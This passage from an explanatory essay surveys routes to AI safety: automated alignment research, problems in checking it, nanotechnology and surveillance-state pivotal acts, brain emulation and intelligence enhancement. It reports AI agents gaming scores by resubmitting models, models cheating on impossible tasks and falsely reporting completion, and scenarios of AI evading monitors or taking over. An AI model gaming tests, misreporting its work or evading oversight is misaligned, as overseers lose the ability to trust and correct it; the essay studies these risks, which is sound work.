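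Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave agents a wider range of problems, covering ten known faults that included deception, agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs and obeying malicious instructions hidden in a document. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to two days proposing training methods and trying them on a small model in runs of about 30 minutes.

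The team measured each fault with three to five public benchmarks. For each benchmark, they calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score a method had closed, then combined the figures with a geometric mean. If a method closed 81% of the gap on one benchmark and 25% on another, its overall score would be √(0.81 × 0.25), or 45%. A method that closed none of the gap on one benchmark would score zero overall. The team also rejected methods that made a model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

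The share of the distance that the best methods closed ranged from 26%, for agreeing with users' mistakes, to 96%, for exploiting flaws in a goal. The methods also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The improvement mostly held up under Petri, a tool Anthropic released in 2025 to test whether a model can be drawn into bad behaviour over several turns of conversation.

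For comparison, 28 safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. The agents did no better when they started from the researchers' ideas.

Another test is closer to what a developer of dangerous AI would need. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours choosing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. With only about 2,400 examples, it closed 65% of the gap in Petri scores across all ten faults. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72% of it. The comparison makes Sonnet 5 look better than it should, because it was working directly to raise this score.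 The early version had also had some alignment training.

Monitors found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts in the main experiment. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. Chen and colleagues warn that an AI trying harder to avoid detection might manipulate the tests in ways they would miss. Another version of their paper has a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). This title fits the evidence better because the agents could only work on faults that people already knew how to measure.

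### The checking problem

Lean rejects a wrong proof, but a wrong theory of alignment may convince everyone who reads it and pass every test that is safe to run, then fail once developers rely on it to control an AI that can take over. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging".

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) examine this problem in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, written for the UK government's AI Security Institute. They distinguish crisp tasks, where experts can reliably tell whether an answer is right, from fuzzy ones, where experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph shows a bus. Fuzzy tasks are dangerous when human judgement is systematically wrong, because training an AI to satisfy human judges then teaches it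 to make the mistakes they miss.

One such task is deciding what an experiment shows about an AI that nobody can safely test. Developers have to study substitutes, such as the AI's answers to questions about honesty or a weaker model's behaviour, then judge how much these reveal about the AI.

Another difficulty is combining the evidence. Suppose ten studies all suggest that a new AI is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. But if all ten rest on the same assumption, and that assumption has a 20% chance of being false, that chance is 20%. Studies by ten copies of the same AI are especially likely to share assumptions, because the copies have the same training. A reader who found no mistake in any of the studies could still be far too confident that the new AI is safe.

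Human researchers make these errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect an AI's errors to be harder to find. An AI may make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, it might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test to the model being tested. It can also produce far more research than people have time to read. Models already misreport their work. When researchers set impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29% of cases. People can catch many such errors now, but they may catch fewer as the tasks get harder.

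Most sciences can recover from mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, and later experiments and theory corrected them. Alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct a mistake, since the experiment that exposes it could be the release of an AI that takes over. The research AI could persuade people that a dangerous successor is safe even if it is trying to help.

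### The case for automating it anyway

In the 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith sees "a real shot" at building an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Building one should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and it might be much easier. So if people could have solved alignment unaided, they could also build this AI and have its help with the rest. The AI might also make alignment possible even if people couldn't have solved it alone. Carlsmith also expects any AI capable of taking over to be capable of this research, so AI that could do it would probably exist for at least some time before anyone lost control.

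Carlsmith divides research by how people check it. In some work, they only check whether a number goes up, as in the experiments by Wen and Chen and their colleagues. Most empirical science takes more judgement, but people have a good record of evaluating it because they can make predictions and run further experiments. Conceptual research, such as philosophy or an overall argument that an AI is safe, is much harder to check because people can only think and argue about it, and their disagreements often last.

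The plan is to automate the empirical work first and use it to improve people's ability to check the conceptual work. AI systems could run thousands of experiments on how people can supervise AI, or search the inside of a neural network for signs of deception. Companies also need to evaluate AI's work in biology, engineering and business, so they have commercial reasons to develop better ways of checking it. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people could build the first expert-level alignment researcher without relying on major conceptual advances that nobody can test.

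Bowkis and colleagues identify a weakness in plans like this. Suppose developers want an AI to design an experiment that shows whether another model is honest. They cannot score this task directly, so they train the AI to predict the results of existing honesty tests and hope that the skill carries over. If those tests do not measure honesty, the AI will learn to predict the results of bad tests. To check whether the skill has carried over, people would have to judge the new experiment, which they could not do in the first place.

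One proposal is to test methods of supervision on questions that experts can answer and ordinary people cannot. If a method helps ordinary people reach the experts' answers, it might also help experts judge an AI that knows more than they do. Such a result would be valuable evidence for Carlsmith's plan, but extending it to such an AI would still be an extrapolation, because nobody would know the right answers.

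Carlsmith later restates a more pessimistic view, that companies will automate long projects by training AI to seek people's long-term approval. On this view, the AI will produce good-looking work in many fields until it takes over to secure more approval. Training cannot correct that failure, because nobody would be left who could penalise it. If this is right, good results in other sciences would offer little reassurance about alignment. The argument depends on AI learning to value approval itself, which training could produce but might not.

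An AI that could do all of alignment research would not be passively safe, because it would know how to build AI and understand what its supervisors look for. A narrow AI could help with the parts that have a reliable test, such as proofs and known faults. People would still have to decide whether those parts added up to a safe system, and a mistake in that decision could undo the benefit of the AI's help.

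### Every developer has to use the method

Even a correct alignment method would not protect against an AI whose developer had not used it. If six developers could each build an AI capable of taking over, and each had an independent 90% chance of adopting the method, the chance that all six would adopt it is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. The first developer to use the method could try to use an aligned AI to protect everyone from the other developers' AIs, but that would be a separate pivotal act, with the political problems that Christiano described.

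Some people will refuse to make their AI safe. Tegmark and Omohundro mention an anonymous hacker who modified an open-source chatbot and gave it the goal "Destroy Humanity". They want the law to require makers of powerful hardware to block programs without a safety proof, much as drug companies must show regulators that a medicine is safe before selling it. This rule would protect people from developers with no interest in safety, but only if every major chip-making country enforced it.

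Whether other developers adopt a safety method depends largely on how much work it takes and whether it makes their products less competitive. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, supports using AI to write verified software but calls it "uncompetitive" as a substitute for general AI. A company that replaced its neural networks with programs it could fully verify might lose its customers to one that did not. The experiment with Sonnet 5 is more encouraging, because its method takes 2,400 examples and a few days, which almost any developer could manage.

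Delay may be harder to avoid than expense. Chen and colleagues could try hundreds of methods because each took half an hour. They expect some serious faults to appear only after an AI has worked independently for days, so each test of a fix would also take days. Developers can often measure gains in ability much sooner. If a method required six months of testing, a company with a three-month lead would have to either let its rivals overtake it or release its AI before the tests were finished.

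A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* suspects that AI may be better suited to improving AI's abilities than to aligning it. Developers can try again after failing to make an AI more capable, but they may not survive failing to align one. Nobody has an agreed way to estimate this risk, so the developers who worry about it least will move fastest. The commenter concludes that society would have to slow them down through law or social pressure.

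## Could a new engineering design stop dangerous AI from being built?

An alignment method only makes AI safer if its developers use the method, whereas a machine that physically prevented others from building dangerous AI would not need their agreement. The usual example of a field powerful enough to produce such a machine is molecular nanotechnology, also called atomically precise manufacturing, which means building large objects with enough control to put atoms where the designer intended. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, does not count carbon nanotubes or today's atom-moving microscopes as examples of this technology, because they do not let anyone manufacture large structures from programmed designs.

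### What Drexler proposed

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed the idea in 1981. In ordinary chemistry, molecules collide at random, and chemists choose conditions in which most collisions give the right product. Drexler's machines would hold reactive molecules and bring them together at chosen points with an accuracy of about 0.1 nanometres, roughly the width of a hydrogen atom. Larger machines would then join the resulting parts into bigger ones.

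Drexler's popular 1986 book, *Engines of Creation*, described microscopic "assemblers" that could copy themselves, which led to public fears that they would multiply out of control. Drexler later preferred a factory about the size of a microwave oven that would turn industrial chemicals into finished products, as Foresight Institute's *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology* describes.

The calculations are in *Nanosystems*, a technical book from 1992. *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024) lists the main figures. Each device would perform more than a million operations a second, and a factory would make a kilogram of products in less than 10,000 seconds (just under three hours). If each operation placed one carbon atom, a kilogram would take about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. One device would perform 10¹⁰ in that time, so the factory would need about five million billion devices.

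Only other machines could build that many machines. Drexler calculated that a production system could also double its own equipment in under 10,000 seconds. At that rate, twenty doublings would turn a gram of machinery into a tonne in a little over two days. If he is right, whoever had the technology first could soon have far more industrial capacity than anyone else.

Rintamaki thinks the mathematics works well enough to be interesting, though real machines might be slower and weaker than the book suggests. But a calculation about a finished factory does not show how to build the first one. A committee reviewed the idea for the US government in the National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006). It wrote that to make large objects, the machines would have to make very few errors, run very fast and waste almost no energy. Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology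 report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* quotes the committee's conclusion that the reliability of such systems was very hard to predict, and that there seemed to be no experiments to support a prediction.

### What people have built

The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley had argued that the machines could not work. A reaction involves many atoms in a tiny space, so there would be no room for the "fingers" needed to control them all, and an atom might stick to the finger holding it. Drexler replied that a machine could position a reactive molecule and let ordinary chemical forces complete the reaction, without gripping every atom.

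Since 2025, CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company, has tested this directly. A scanning tunnelling microscope normally moves a sharp metal tip over a surface, but researchers rarely know exactly how the atoms at the end of the tip are arranged. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam et al., 2025) describes a microscope with the reverse setup. Its moving part is a flat piece of silicon, and the surface below carries tall molecules of known structure, each of which serves as both a tip and a chemical tool. The team lined up a molecule with a chosen hydrogen atom on the silicon, switched off the voltage and moved the two sides together until the hydrogen transferred to the molecule. This worked in 27 of 28 trials.

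The company then added atoms as well as removing them. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes placing nine pairs of carbon atoms in an X, and joining one pair to another to make a chain of four. Making two such chains side by side takes four steps, which succeeded 93%, 97%, 92% and 84% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives about a 70% chance of completing all four steps without a mistake.

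Redesigning a tool can reduce its mistakes. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that left carbon on bare silicon about 54% of the time and often pulled a silicon atom away instead. The team replaced one germanium atom in the tool with carbon and shortened the tool's legs. The new tool removed silicon in all 163 trials.

*Mechanosynthesis*, an article from a cryonics newsletter, concludes that these results support Drexler against Smalley on the central point. That is true for the few reactions tested, but the results all come from one company, which worked in a vacuum at −196 °C or colder, one operation at a time. Rintamaki lists five milestones: mechanically guided reactions, three-dimensional structures, motors, assemblers and an object large enough to see. The company has reached the first and is just starting on the second.

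One of Drexler's designs for an assembler has about four million atoms. If placing each atom took one step, with one error per million steps and no way to correct errors, the chance of building a perfect assembler would be about 2%. Even 163 successes in a row cannot rule out an error rate of around one in fifty. A practical factory would therefore have to find and correct its mistakes. Blue and colleagues did this by hand when they noticed a stray silicon atom and removed it.

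### Can AI shorten the path?

Drexler's original route began with proteins, the molecules that do most of the mechanical work in cells. Engineers would design proteins that could build better machines, and those machines would build still better ones. The difficulty was finding a protein that folds into a single useful shape. *Protein engineering*, a 2026 status report, puts the number of possible proteins with 100 building blocks at about 10¹³⁰.

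In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler writes that AlphaFold and newer design programs have removed this obstacle after 40 disappointing years. The evidence so far is more mixed. *AI-Driven Enzyme Engineering*, a 2025 review, reports that some artificial enzymes (proteins that speed up reactions) work about as well as natural ones, but many designs fold wrongly in the laboratory. *Benchmarking Generative AI Protein Models Reveals Differences Between Structural and Sequence-based Approaches* compares 13 programs and finds that they can produce working versions of a virus's enzyme, but these are less active than the original.

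Drexler accepts that getting from proteins to factories will take several more generations of materials and devices. He expects design to be the bottleneck again, with AI setting the pace. *Drexler's Nanotech Software* disputes that design is the bottleneck. It notes that industry still makes hydrogen with equipment that needs the rare metal iridium, although people once expected engineered enzymes to replace such methods. It argues that before anyone produces more designs, someone should explain why that never happened.

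If the writer is right, a narrow AI that designed excellent proteins would leave most of the work of developing nanotechnology undone. Such an AI could be as safe as AlphaFold, but none of its designs would stop anyone from building dangerous AI. Nanotechnology is so far from what people can do now that it easily meets the condition that they could not soon get the result themselves. That distance also makes it uncertain that AI could develop nanotechnology in time, because many of the remaining steps involve slow laboratory work.

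### "Melt all GPUs"

Yudkowsky's best-known example of a pivotal act assumes that somebody has finished this work. In his 2021 conversation with Ngo, he imagined an AI that designs self-copying nanomachines that work in the open air, melt the world's GPUs, and do nothing else. He uses the example to show how much power a pivotal act needs and does not propose carrying it out. He has a different act in mind, and an AI would be easier to align for that one. He has not named it because it too lies outside the range of policies that people consider acceptable to discuss.

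The example can also be used to test alignment proposals. In MIRI's version of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky suggests asking how a proposal would help align an AI that could shut down all the GPUs in the world. He thinks many clever-sounding proposals fail this test, because the AI would either be too weak for the task or strong enough but hard to align.

He thinks this task is needlessly hard to align because of where the machines would have to work. A factory is a controlled place where few things can go wrong. Machines released into the world would meet situations nobody had anticipated, and they would have to recognise the right chips everywhere without harming people, hospitals or power stations.

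### Designing machines without thinking about people

Yudkowsky nonetheless thinks nanotechnology would be a safer subject for a powerful AI than alignment research. He told Ngo that if humanity survives at all, he hopes it does so by using a superintelligence only for nanoscale engineering, which he called "lethally dangerous, but still less dangerous". An AI that understood only chemistry and mechanics would not know how to manipulate its supervisors or build a successor.

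He later described in an online discussion how developers might keep it that way. They would teach the AI nothing about minds or AI, and set an alarm to go off if it began reasoning about either. If the alarm went off, they would have to end the whole project. He argued that stopping only that line of thought and carrying on would be fatal, because a similar thought would eventually escape detection. He expected the project to fail even with these precautions, but thought it had somewhat better odds than the alternatives.

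A participant in the discussion objected that people might be unable to design the necessary technology without thinking about minds. This is a serious problem for any machine meant to stop other people, because developers who wanted to keep their chips would hide them, shield them or attack the machines. A successful design would have to anticipate what they would try. An AI could design a stronger material or a smaller motor without knowing that people exist, but those parts would not make the result pivotal.

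People could do the thinking about opponents themselves and give the AI only the chemistry. They would then have to specify how the machines should behave in an open environment, and check a design more complicated than anything engineers have built. A mistake in either step could be catastrophic once the machines could copy themselves.

The AI might also need experimental data, not only a description of the problem. Yudkowsky is confident that advanced nanotechnology is physically possible, since living cells already contain molecular machines. Another participant replied that existing research comes from different laboratories with different equipment, and that many possible realities are consistent with it. Even a superintelligence could list those possibilities without knowing which was true. To find out, it would have to run experiments, probably with a lot of robotic labour. An AI that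 plans and runs such a programme for months has abilities that a system like AlphaFold lacks, and is hard to call passively safe.

Nanotechnology could also increase the danger before removing it. Drexler expects atomically precise manufacturing to produce computers that greatly outperform today's. AI developers could use these computers to train more powerful systems, unless the people who controlled the technology kept it from them. Drexler treats nanotechnology as secondary to AI, because more ordinary advances in robotics and automated research have similar implications.

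### The Narrow AI Nanny

A government might try to stop dangerous AI without any new physical technology. In *Narrow AI Nanny*, Alexey Turchin assumes that nobody can make a self-improving superintelligence safe and asks how to prevent one from appearing. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had earlier proposed an "AI Nanny" to watch over the world, but his would itself be superintelligent, so people would first have to work out how to make a superintelligence safe. Turchin's version instead uses narrow systems that get their power from enormous amounts of data and the resources of a state.

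The plan has four steps:

1. A state gains a decisive advantage over all others and knows that it has one.
2. It uses the advantage to take control of the world.
3. It sets up a global surveillance system, the "AI police", to find unauthorised AI research and other threats to humanity.
4. It bans advanced AI research or lets it continue slowly along a safe path.

Turchin calls this the most logical course for a hypothetical rational agent and adds that it is "not what we recommend".

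Turchin thinks such an advantage is most likely to arise in an American or Chinese intelligence agency, which can use published research without sharing its own. His precedent is the machine Alan Turing designed to break German codes in the Second World War. It did one narrow task, and the Allies could tell they were ahead because Germany did not switch to harder codes. A state that knew its rivals' secrets could likewise be sure it was ahead. It might then make them accept inspections without a war, although Turchin thinks it might first have to demonstrate that it could disarm them.

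Turchin wrote in about 2018, when narrow AI was advancing and general AI seemed to lag behind. Since then, general models have become the strongest systems in many fields, and private companies build the best-known ones. A commenter on the forum version of *Narrow AI Nanny*, who had worked in cryptography, thought the US National Security Agency was 20 to 30 years ahead of public research on codes but saw no reason to think it had a similar lead in AI. General AI might therefore arrive before a state that relied on narrow systems could act.

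The dangers are severe even if the technology works. Turchin expects any such advantage to last a year at most, so a government would be under pressure to act before it was sure. The attempt could start a world war if the government had overestimated its lead, and success could produce a totalitarian world government that nobody could remove. Officials might use the surveillance system for their own profit, and a state that set out to conquer the world would more likely be motivated by nationalism than by AI safety.

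Turchin concludes that this could still be the only chance of stopping a hostile superintelligence. That follows only if every other approach is nearly hopeless. If alignment or an international agreement has a reasonable chance of working, this plan would put that chance at risk, because it could begin with a nuclear war. Critch objects to any plan to shut down rivals by force. Turchin would prefer countries to set up a United Nations committee peacefully, though the committee would still need some way to detect forbidden research.

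The software in this plan might have no goals of its own, but that does not make it passively safe, because people can do enormous harm with a system that lets one government overpower all the others.

### How much time would success buy?

If one of these plans worked and nobody else could build dangerous AI, the people in charge would want to use the time to prepare a more powerful AI that was safe. Thomas Cederborg argues in *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time* that they might have very little time, because they could start competing with one another.

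Cederborg makes the starting conditions as favourable as possible. A group of people enhance their own intelligence in stages, trying each new method on only a quarter of the group in case it has side effects. They build a limited AI that uploads them, permanently removes the threat from rival projects and keeps everyone calm and sane. A majority of the group can vote to launch a "sovereign" AI, which would act independently to shape the world. The group can also vote to exclude members whose enhancement has gone wrong.

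The most recently enhanced members then realise that the latest method has changed their values. If the rest of the group finds out, it may exclude them. They therefore have a reason to persuade everyone to launch a sovereign AI immediately, while they can still influence its design. They may also be the most persuasive people in the group.

Ordinary politics could have the same effect. Suppose launching an AI needs two-thirds of the votes in a referendum, and 70% of voters favour a particular design. If their share falls by one percentage point a year, they will still have enough votes after three years but not after four. They might launch the AI before they have finished checking it, because waiting would mean losing the power to decide.

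A rushed launch is dangerous because an AI can faithfully pursue a goal that turns out to be terrible. Cederborg's example is a version of coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI that would do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. In this version, delegates for each person would negotiate over what the AI does. This design gives extra influence to people who want to hurt others, and the flaw went unnoticed for years even though the proposal was well known. Someone who can build an AI that pursues its assigned goal may not be good at finding flaws in that goal.

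One commenter replied that an act that doesn't provide ample time is not pivotal. Another pointed out that Arbital's definition requires only a drastic improvement in humanity's chances. Shutting down rival projects would be pivotal if it raised the chance of survival from 10% to 60%, even if most of the remaining danger came from a rushed launch.

Cederborg's main scenario has so many details that it is unlikely to happen exactly as described. Cederborg uses it only to show that people cannot count on having time later. Rules such as a compulsory delay before any launch might help, but whoever had just stopped every other AI project would control something worth fighting over, and might be able to change the rules. Cederborg therefore wants people to start looking for flaws in proposed goals now. This work can be done without AI and could prevent a disaster even if people never find a goal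 that everyone accepts.

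## Could biology or neuroscience make people capable enough to solve the problem?

Alignment work, including finding the flaws in a proposed goal, depends on how well people can think and how long they have. Two of the potential pivotal acts on Arbital's list would change these directly by making people much more intelligent or by copying researchers' minds onto fast computers. A cure for cancer would save many lives, but roughly the same people would still be working on alignment with the same deadline.

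In Arbital's illustration of the second act, people have an AI that can build molecular machines but may not model human minds in any detail. They tell it to build a device that scans brains and runs them at high speed with as little error as possible. They then use the device to upload 50 researchers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed. In one calendar year the uploads would do

50 × 10,000 = 500,000 researcher-years

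of work. Half a million ordinary researchers would do the same total in a year, but they would have only that year to build on one another's results. Each upload would live through about 190 years in a single week. The group could spend decades on an idea, find the mistake and start again before anyone outside had noticed.

The uploaded people's speed would help much less with experiments on ordinary computers. A month-long training run would feel to them like more than 800 years, so they would have to rely mostly on theory. Arbital accepts that they might still fail to solve alignment, but counts the upload as pivotal because they would no longer be in an equal race with the rest of the world.

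### What an emulation needs

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes emulating a brain from simulating it. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the brain, while an emulation also has to reproduce the internal processes that cause them, at some chosen level of detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood event the diary left out, it would probably invent an answer. An emulation would either have the memory or say that it did not. Uploaded researchers would need this kind of accuracy, because their job would be to think about questions nobody has answered yet.

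Uploading a person would start with scanning their brain. Researchers preserve a dead brain, cut it into extremely thin slices, photograph the slices through microscopes and trace every neuron (nerve cell) from one picture to the next. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. The process destroys the brain, so nobody could be uploaded this way and survive in their own body.

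A connectome does not show how each neuron behaves. To interpret it, researchers also have to record living neurons, identify the proteins at their connections and learn how those connections change with experience. A computer can then run the resulting model, which needs a real or simulated body to provide sensory input and carry out its actions.

### What people have mapped and modelled

Scanning has become much cheaper. The first connectome, of the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron. Recent work on young zebrafish costs about $100 per neuron. In September 2026, an international team published a map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, with 166,700 neurons and 124 million connections. According to UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*, seven electron microscopes took a year to produce the images, and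 AI assembled them.

Mammal brains are much harder to map. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience* describes a map of a tiny piece of mouse brain containing 200,000 cells and 523 million connections. A whole mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, and a human brain has about 86 billion.

Recording the activity of neurons is further behind. Zanichelli and colleagues found that nobody had recorded individual signals from more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) reports that the best recordings of *C. elegans* cover about half its neurons, and only when the worm is held still.

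The most widely discussed attempt to run a connectome is a virtual fruit fly. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes how the company connected a model of a fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections, to a simulated body. The virtual fly followed taste cues toward food, stopped to clean dust off its antennae, and then ate. But the model cannot learn and leaves out nearly all the effects of hormones and hunger. The engineers also set by hand how strongly certain neurons steered the body, and separate software moved the legs.

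Two weeks after Eon announced its fly, Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington released a paper about making a fly's simulated body walk using a model of a worm's nervous system. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the team trained an artificial neural network to turn signals from the worm's neurons into movements of the fly's legs. A worm has no legs, so the skill must have come largely from the training. Eon's head of engineering agreed that its own fly was "not a full blown copy".

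Lifelike behaviour is therefore weak evidence that an emulation is accurate. An error in the emulation could be much harder to notice in an uploaded researcher. The upload might talk fluently and remember its friends, yet have poorer judgement than the original person, and this might show only after months of work.

Schons expects an accurate emulation of a fly or small fish brain within three to eight years, a mouse brain in the 2030s and a human brain by the late 2040s, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The human forecast could be off by 20 to 50 years. The first human emulation would probably combine data from many brains, so it would not have any particular researcher's memories or knowledge. Schons began studying emulation mainly to reduce the risks from AI, but has become less sure that it would help because AI is advancing so quickly.

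### How fast could an emulated researcher think?

Existing hardware could not come close to Arbital's 10,000-fold speed. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo whose writer used Claude for many of the calculations, estimates that one emulation would need about 20,000 NVIDIA H100 chips and run at most five times faster than a person. Fifty emulated researchers would therefore need a million chips. At $2 per chip per hour, they would cost about $17.5 billion a year and do at most 250 researcher-years of work in that time, so each researcher-year would cost at least $70 million.

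The speed is limited because the model has to update every neuron 10,000 times per simulated second, and all the chips must finish one update before starting the next. At ten times normal speed, each update would have to finish in 10 millionths of a second, but the calculations alone take about 11 millionths. At 10,000 times normal speed, each update would have only 10 billionths of a second. Light travels three metres in that time, so a signal could not cross a large computer hall.

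A simplified copy of a brain might run faster and cost much less. According to the memo, such a copy could probably predict what a person would do in the next few seconds, but it is unlikely to stay accurate over months of thought. Learning depends on molecular details that neuroscientists do not yet understand, and drugs that alter them can change a person's mood, memory and personality. An emulation with slightly wrong rules for learning might be "effectively drunk or insane".

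These estimates are rough, and a much more capable AI might find better hardware or a more efficient model, as Arbital's example assumes. But that AI can build molecular machines and design a brain scanner without testing it on a simulated human brain. Even if its makers kept it ignorant of human minds, it would not be passively safe.

### Brain research could also speed up AI

One of the existential catastrophes on Arbital's list begins with a brain scan detailed enough for researchers to work out how the cortex and cerebellum process information. Somebody soon uses the same methods to build an unaligned AI. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (tsvibt), who works on raising human intelligence, also warns in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* that a partly successful emulation could be a major advance towards AGI. Unlike a person's brain, the emulation could keep growing because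 no skull would limit its size.

The dangerous use of brain research, building AI, might become possible before uploading, because an AI developer would need only the general methods by which brains learn, while uploading a researcher also requires an accurate record of that person's brain. An early emulation might also have distorted values. According to Benson-Tilsen, the parts of the brain beneath the cortex are especially important to values, and they would take more work to model accurately because their structure is more varied than the cortex's.

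The memo gives a less worrying estimate. Spending $100 million on emulation before AGI would, by its calculation, bring AGI forward by only about a day, because neuroscience contributes little to progress in AI. This figure is an average over many possible results, so it offers little reassurance about a rare discovery of the kind Arbital describes. But such a discovery is less likely to decide the outcome than it would have been ten years ago, because AI developers already have methods that work well without copying the brain.

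### Selecting and editing embryos

Enhancement avoids many of these problems by starting with a working human brain. The mildest method is embryo selection. Couples who use in vitro fertilisation often have several embryos to choose from. A clinic can read each embryo's DNA, add up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict its IQ, and implant the one with the highest prediction.

In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated that choosing the better of two embryos would add about 4 IQ points on average, the best of ten about 11.5, the best of 100 about 19 and the best of 1,000 about 24. Each additional embryo adds less because extreme scores are rare. Shulman and Bostrom assumed that the predicted scores of sibling embryos had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 7.5 IQ points. The best of ten is on average 1.54 standard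 deviations above the mean, so the gain is 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points.

Current predictions are less accurate than this. Benson-Tilsen cites a genetic score that explains about 12% of the variation in IQ. With that score, the standard deviation of predicted IQ among siblings would be about 3.7 points, and choosing the highest-scoring of ten would add just under six points. This is close to the five-point gain described on Arbital as too small to matter.

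Benson-Tilsen wants to create many people with an IQ of about 205, seven standard deviations above average. Only about one person in a trillion would be that intelligent by chance, and only about 100 billion people have ever lived. The most promising method is germline engineering, which means giving a child chosen genes that the child can pass on. Scientists might edit the DNA of stem cells. Or they might make cells in a laboratory divide as they do when forming eggs and sperm, pick the best results, combine them and repeat. The second approach would allow many rounds of selection before a single child was born.

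Benson-Tilsen calculates that ten standard deviations of selection on today's genetic scores would add more than 50 IQ points. A child of average parents would then have an IQ of about 150. On a standard bell curve, more than three million people alive today score that high. Reaching an IQ of 205 would require better predictions or parents with exceptionally high IQs. The calculation also assumes that the effects of genetic variants would still add up in combinations no person has ever had.

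Once the genes are chosen, the main unsolved step is getting the chemical marks on the DNA right. These marks help control which genes are active, and an embryo with the wrong ones may not develop normally. Scientists do not fully understand which marks a healthy embryo needs or how to restore them in cells that have spent months in a laboratory.

### Enhancing adults

Adults could start work much sooner, but their brains are harder to change. A commenter on *What does LessWrong/EA think of human intelligence* points out that an embryo might need a few hundred edits in one cell, whereas an adult would need edits in billions of cells. The editing tools can damage DNA, many of the relevant genes are no longer active in adults, and some periods when the brain learns most easily have passed. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic upper limit for adults is a gain of 30 to 45 IQ points.

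Another possibility is to use electrodes to connect distant parts of one brain, or two people's brains. Benson-Tilsen thinks linking parts of one brain would probably take more than a million connections to make a major difference, while current implants provide fewer than 10,000. Their electrodes also kill more neurons than they record from. Linking two people might take far fewer connections, but it is uncertain how much this would help them solve hard problems.

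Nobody has shown that any of these methods would produce a 45-point gain in adults. A gain that large in people who were already leading researchers could be very valuable, and might even meet Arbital's standard.

### Objections to enhancement

A child cannot consent to an experiment on its genes, and a mistake could affect its whole life. Benson-Tilsen replies that designers could also choose genes for exceptional health and sanity. This would reduce the risk only as far as scientists understood what the genes did. Some harmful effects might not appear until adulthood. *SFF's HSEE grant round* is a call for projects on intelligence enhancement. It favours genetic methods partly because they could also prevent disease, but says they are harder to improve by trial and error than engineering methods.

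Many countries prohibit pregnancies with edited embryos. In 2019 a Chinese court sentenced the scientist He Jiankui to three years in prison after he produced the first babies with edited genomes. Benson-Tilsen accepts that germline engineering is the most politically contentious approach. A programme to produce much more intelligent children would probably meet stronger opposition than one to prevent a serious disease.

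More intelligent people could also build dangerous AI sooner. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), Benson-Tilsen expects enhancement to lower the risk from AI, but invites counterarguments. Extra intelligence might help alignment more than it helps work on AI's abilities, because alignment depends more on judgement. But enhanced people would choose their own careers, and AI companies would have good reason to recruit them.

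### Would they grow up in time?

Enhanced children would need 20 to 25 years before they could do research. A commenter on *New cause area human intelligence amplification* calls this delay the biggest difficulty with using enhancement to reduce the risk from AI. Even if clinics could safely enhance children in 2030, which is optimistic, the first of them would not start work until between 2050 and 2055. The 2026 memo on emulation forecasts AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. Häggström thinks AI may start improving itself within months.

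According to the original post, bringing enhancement forward by ten years would still reduce the risk over 40 or 50 years. The size of the reduction depends on how soon dangerous AI is likely to arrive. Suppose enhanced researchers would be ready in 45 years, and extra funding could cut that to 35. If dangerous AI has a 2% chance of arriving each year, the chance that the researchers are ready first rises from 40% to 49%. If the yearly chance is 10%, it rises only from about 1% to 2.5%.

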